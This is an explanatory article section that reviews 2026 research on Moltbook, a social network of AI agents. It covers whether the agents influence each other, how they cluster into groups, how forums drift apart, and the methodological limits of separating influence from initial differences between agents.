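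Owners choose an agent's language model, write the standing instructions that give it its personality and interests, and can step in at any time. DW reports that critics think people wrote many of the posts, and The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* describes a dramatic "agent" post that a person made by exploiting a hole in the site's database. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that public traces alone cannot show how far the agents' actions come from their own decisions. Agents may also share an owner. The security company Wiz found that the 1.5 million agents then registered belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each.

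Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr. The site is still running. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, collected about 3.3 million posts and 17.7 million comments up to 31 July. Activity peaked in the second week, after which comments levelled off but the number of posts kept falling. Tens of thousands of agents were active for less than two weeks, and only hundreds for three months or more.

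### Stable averages and diverse agents

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ran the most detailed early test of whether agents change one another. They collected 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the platform's launch to 8 February, and averaged the embeddings of each day's posts. After the first few days the average barely changed, with similarities between days close to 1, while the similarity between individual posts stayed low.

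These two results are compatible because averaging removes individual differences. If two typical posts have a similarity of 0.1 and the mix of posts stays the same, the averages of 10,000 posts from each of two days will still have a similarity of about 0.999. A population permanently split into two camps could produce the same figures, so a stable average is little evidence for or against clusters.

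Li, Li and Zhou therefore also measured whether posts were bunching together. For each post p, they found the ten most similar posts from the same day and averaged the similarities:

$$S_{10}(p)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{q\in N_{10}(p)}\cos(v_p,v_q)$$

Here $v_p$ is the embedding of post p, and $N_{10}(p)$ is the set of its ten nearest neighbours. If the platform were collapsing into ever tighter groups, these values would keep rising. They rose for about three days, as the number of posts grew rapidly, and then their distribution hardly changed. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that Moltbook did not collapse into an echo chamber.

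The measure could still miss a split in the population. Tens of thousands of posts appear each day, so a post's ten nearest neighbours may be equally close before and after the split. General-purpose embeddings also separate opposing stances poorly, as the retrieval tests above showed. The result is good evidence that topics did not narrow, but much weaker evidence about values.

To look for influence between agents, Li, Li and Zhou took each occasion on which an agent commented on a post. They compared that post with a fixed number of the agent's own posts, such as 20, from just before the comment and the same number from just after:

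$$\Delta = \text{similarity after} - \text{similarity before}$$

A positive Δ means that the agent's writing moved toward the post. This might happen only because everyone was discussing the same news, so the researchers repeated the calculation with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. If similarity rises by 0.03 for both kinds of post, the comment probably made no difference. Δ centred on zero and looked much the same for both kinds. Votes had no visible effect either, since an agent's next posts were no closer to its popular posts than to its unpopular ones.

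This test would detect a strong effect from a single contact but could easily miss weak effects that accumulate. An agent that comments on hundreds of posts and drifts toward their average moves only slightly toward any one of them. In the simulations with soft bounds, shifts that small were enough to merge clusters. Agents may also be influenced by posts they read without commenting on, which leaves no public trace.

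*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, partly disagrees. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, their content moved away from their stated personas, and they converged on the norms of interaction in their communities. These findings conflict less than they seem to, since an agent can post more often and adopt a forum's conventions while writing about the same things. In the same data, early hostile posts in a thread led to more conflict in the replies. But *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) found little evidence in almost 2.9 million posts that negative sentiment spread from one day to the next. Agents seem to react to the text in front of them, but it is less clear that the effect lasts.

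One reason could be that the agents lack memory. Li, Li and Zhou list memory as a feature of Moltbook's agents, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues say that nothing persists between sessions. Whether an agent has memory probably depends on its owner's setup, which outsiders generally cannot see. In the naming game described above, agents without memory never reached agreement, even when they met at random. Weak influence on Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents ignore distant views in particular, because they may retain little of any view.

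### Who replies to whom

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) maps contacts between agents during Moltbook's first twelve days, using 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments. Li, Li and Zhou had about 14 times as many posts from nearly the same period, so counts from different Moltbook studies are hard to compare.

Price and colleagues built one network linking agents that posted in the same forums and another linking each commenter to the author of the post. Agents look segregated in the posting network, since 88 per cent posted in only one forum, but much less so in the comment network. When an algorithm divided each network into densely linked groups, 70 per cent of comment links ran between groups, compared with 35 per cent of links in the posting network. A researcher who looked only at where agents post would overestimate how isolated they are.

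Only about 1 per cent of the comment links from one agent to another were reciprocated. The data contain at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments, so the true share may be higher.

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) compares a 2 February snapshot of 17,417 agents and 161,320 links with shuffled networks in which every agent kept its number of links but not its partners. The real network had more clustering, meaning that two agents linked to a third were more often linked to each other, and its groups were more distinct. Chance and differences in activity therefore do not explain the grouping, but common interests or common owners could. Price and colleagues found a tight group of 14 accounts that all promoted the cryptocurrency Nano, with names such as XNO_Advocate_Bot. Their owners had presumably set them up to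 say the same thing, although the group looks like an echo chamber on a map.

In April, Zerhoudi and colleagues asked whether all this contact amounted to social life. They had 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Posts with at least one comment | 40.4% |
| Median time to the first comment, where there was one | 55 seconds |
| Commented threads in which no comment received a reply | 85.6% |
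| Authors absent from the comments on their own post | 91.4% |
| Two-way links between agents | 3.3% |
| Comments with no argumentative connection to the post | 64.6% |
| Comments that disagreed with the post | 0.01% |

They compare the 3.3 per cent with 22 per cent for follower links on Twitter, and think Moltbook has the form of a social network without its function. But one-way contact doesn't rule out influence. In the HK model with unequal bounds, one agent's opinion can move toward that of another that never responds. The lack of connection between comments and posts is a more serious problem, because an agent can hardly move toward a view, or reject it as too distant, without engaging with it. However, the classifier used to measure this connection was trained on human debates and may miss some of the ways agents respond.

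Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and identified six changes. Hard limits, such as a cap on posting, changed agents' behaviour immediately. Agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step in the checklist. A redesign of the checklist after 1 March halved the number of posts per day. Thousands of agents can therefore change in the same direction at the same time without influencing one another.

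### Forums that drew apart while their members stayed the same

The best evidence of groups separating on Moltbook comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*. They used an archive of 3.1 million posts from 27 January to 6 May and studied 42 forums in detail. For each week, they measured how similar the posts within each forum were and how much vocabulary differed between forums.

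Posts became more similar in 23 of the 42 forums, and in 12 of these the trend was too strong to attribute to chance. In eight others, posts became clearly less similar. Vocabularies became more different in 816 of the 861 pairs of forums, and the average difference rose by about a third. This resembles the pattern in a bounded-confidence model, where opinions converge within groups as the groups move further apart.

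Newcomers' first posts already resembled the forum they joined more than a randomly chosen other forum, and agents who fitted in stayed active longer. But the agents who stayed longest did not grow more alike. Posts closer to a forum's average also scored slightly higher. A similarity 0.1 higher was associated with a score about 3 per cent higher.

A small example shows how sorting alone can separate two groups. Suppose one forum has six agents with opinion 0.3 and four with opinion 0.7, and another has four at 0.3 and six at 0.7. If every agent posts, the average posted opinions are 0.46 and 0.54. If the minority in each forum stops posting, the averages become 0.3 and 0.7. The gap grows from 0.08 to 0.4 even though no agent has changed its opinion.

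Later data make the separation less certain. Di Ciocco and colleagues, who followed the platform for almost three months longer, found that forums became less distinct, especially toward the end, and that their content matched their names less closely over time. They compared embeddings of post titles across many more forums, whereas Li, Han and colleagues compared words in whole posts from a selected few. Falling activity may also explain some of the growing difference in vocabulary, because two small samples of text share fewer words than two large ones, even when both come from the same source.

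Di Ciocco and colleagues also grouped forums by who commented in them and checked whether the forums in each group had similar content. On Reddit in 2008, when users could first create their own forums, the average similarity within groups was 0.61, compared with 0.34 for random groupings. On Moltbook it was 0.43, compared with 0.35. Agents concentrated their comments in fewer forums than Reddit users did, but content explained their choices less well. Agents may therefore be attracted to similar content, but only fairly weakly.

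Two other studies from the second half of 2026 looked for gradual change and found little sign of a steady direction. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, sampled up to 750 recent posts at a time throughout April and May. Much of the resemblance between samples disappeared within hours, and a weaker part faded more slowly. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports no consistent direction in how word meanings changed on Moltbook, but it compared only seven time intervals, too few to exclude a slow trend.

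### Influence or initial difference

Two groups of agents with different views may have grown apart through selective contact, or their models and instructions may have differed from the start. The two explanations predict different things:

| Observation | Influence divided the agents | The agents already differed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts written before any contact | The later groups overlap | The later groups are already apart |
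| One agent's posts over time | They move toward what the agent reads | They stay put, or change whatever it reads |
| Agents with the same model and instructions in different groups | They grow apart | They remain alike |
| A random change in what agents read | The groups change | The groups hardly change |

A single snapshot of a platform cannot show whether bounded-confidence dynamics split its agents into two like-minded camps, because agents with different model defaults who comment mostly on posts like their own would produce the same pattern.

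Following agents over time does not reliably show whether they influence one another. If an owner has two agents that often comment on each other's posts, and edits the instructions of one on Monday and makes the same edit to the other on Tuesday, the second will appear to follow the first. Li, Han and colleagues cite a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that observational data on networks generally cannot separate influence from the tendency of similar individuals to associate. The problem arises whenever a hidden trait affects both whom an agent contacts and how it later behaves. Researchers can compare agents that match on such traits only if the traits are observable, and on Moltbook an agent's model, instructions and memory are mostly hidden.

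For the first two rows of the table, the evidence from the Moltbook studies favours initial differences. Newcomers resembled their forums from their first post, and established agents did not converge. This evidence is not conclusive, because agents following the checklist visit the feed before they post, so a first post may already reflect what the agent has just read. Both processes could also operate together, with agents choosing a forum that suits them and then changing a little.

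Testing the last two rows requires an experiment. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* has already placed its own agents on Moltbook, so a similar study could randomly assign identical agents to different forums and check whether they diverge. Records of what agents read would also help. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports no known earlier study of AI agents as consumers of recommended content.

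### Other platforms and the lack of value measurements

Chirper.ai, an older social network for AI agents, is the closest comparison to Moltbook. Li, Li and Zhou list it as having about 65,000 agents active over months, compared with about 2.6 million registered on Moltbook, and no memory for individual agents. The platform presets the language models its agents run on, which should make at least one source of initial difference between them easier to identify. Other well-known agent societies, such as Generative Agents with 25 characters and Project Sid with about 1,000, were closed simulations.

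None of the platform studies described here measured values over time. They tracked topics, vocabulary, sentiment, votes and contacts, but none gave the same agents a value questionnaire twice or checked whether members of different forums made different choices elsewhere. They therefore cannot show whether any group on Moltbook meets the conditions set out above for a value cluster. The nearest substitute is the simulated society in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*. The paper does not claim that the society's conversations reproduce how human values change over time, and because its prompts are fixed, it is no better a guide to agents whose owners can rewrite their instructions.
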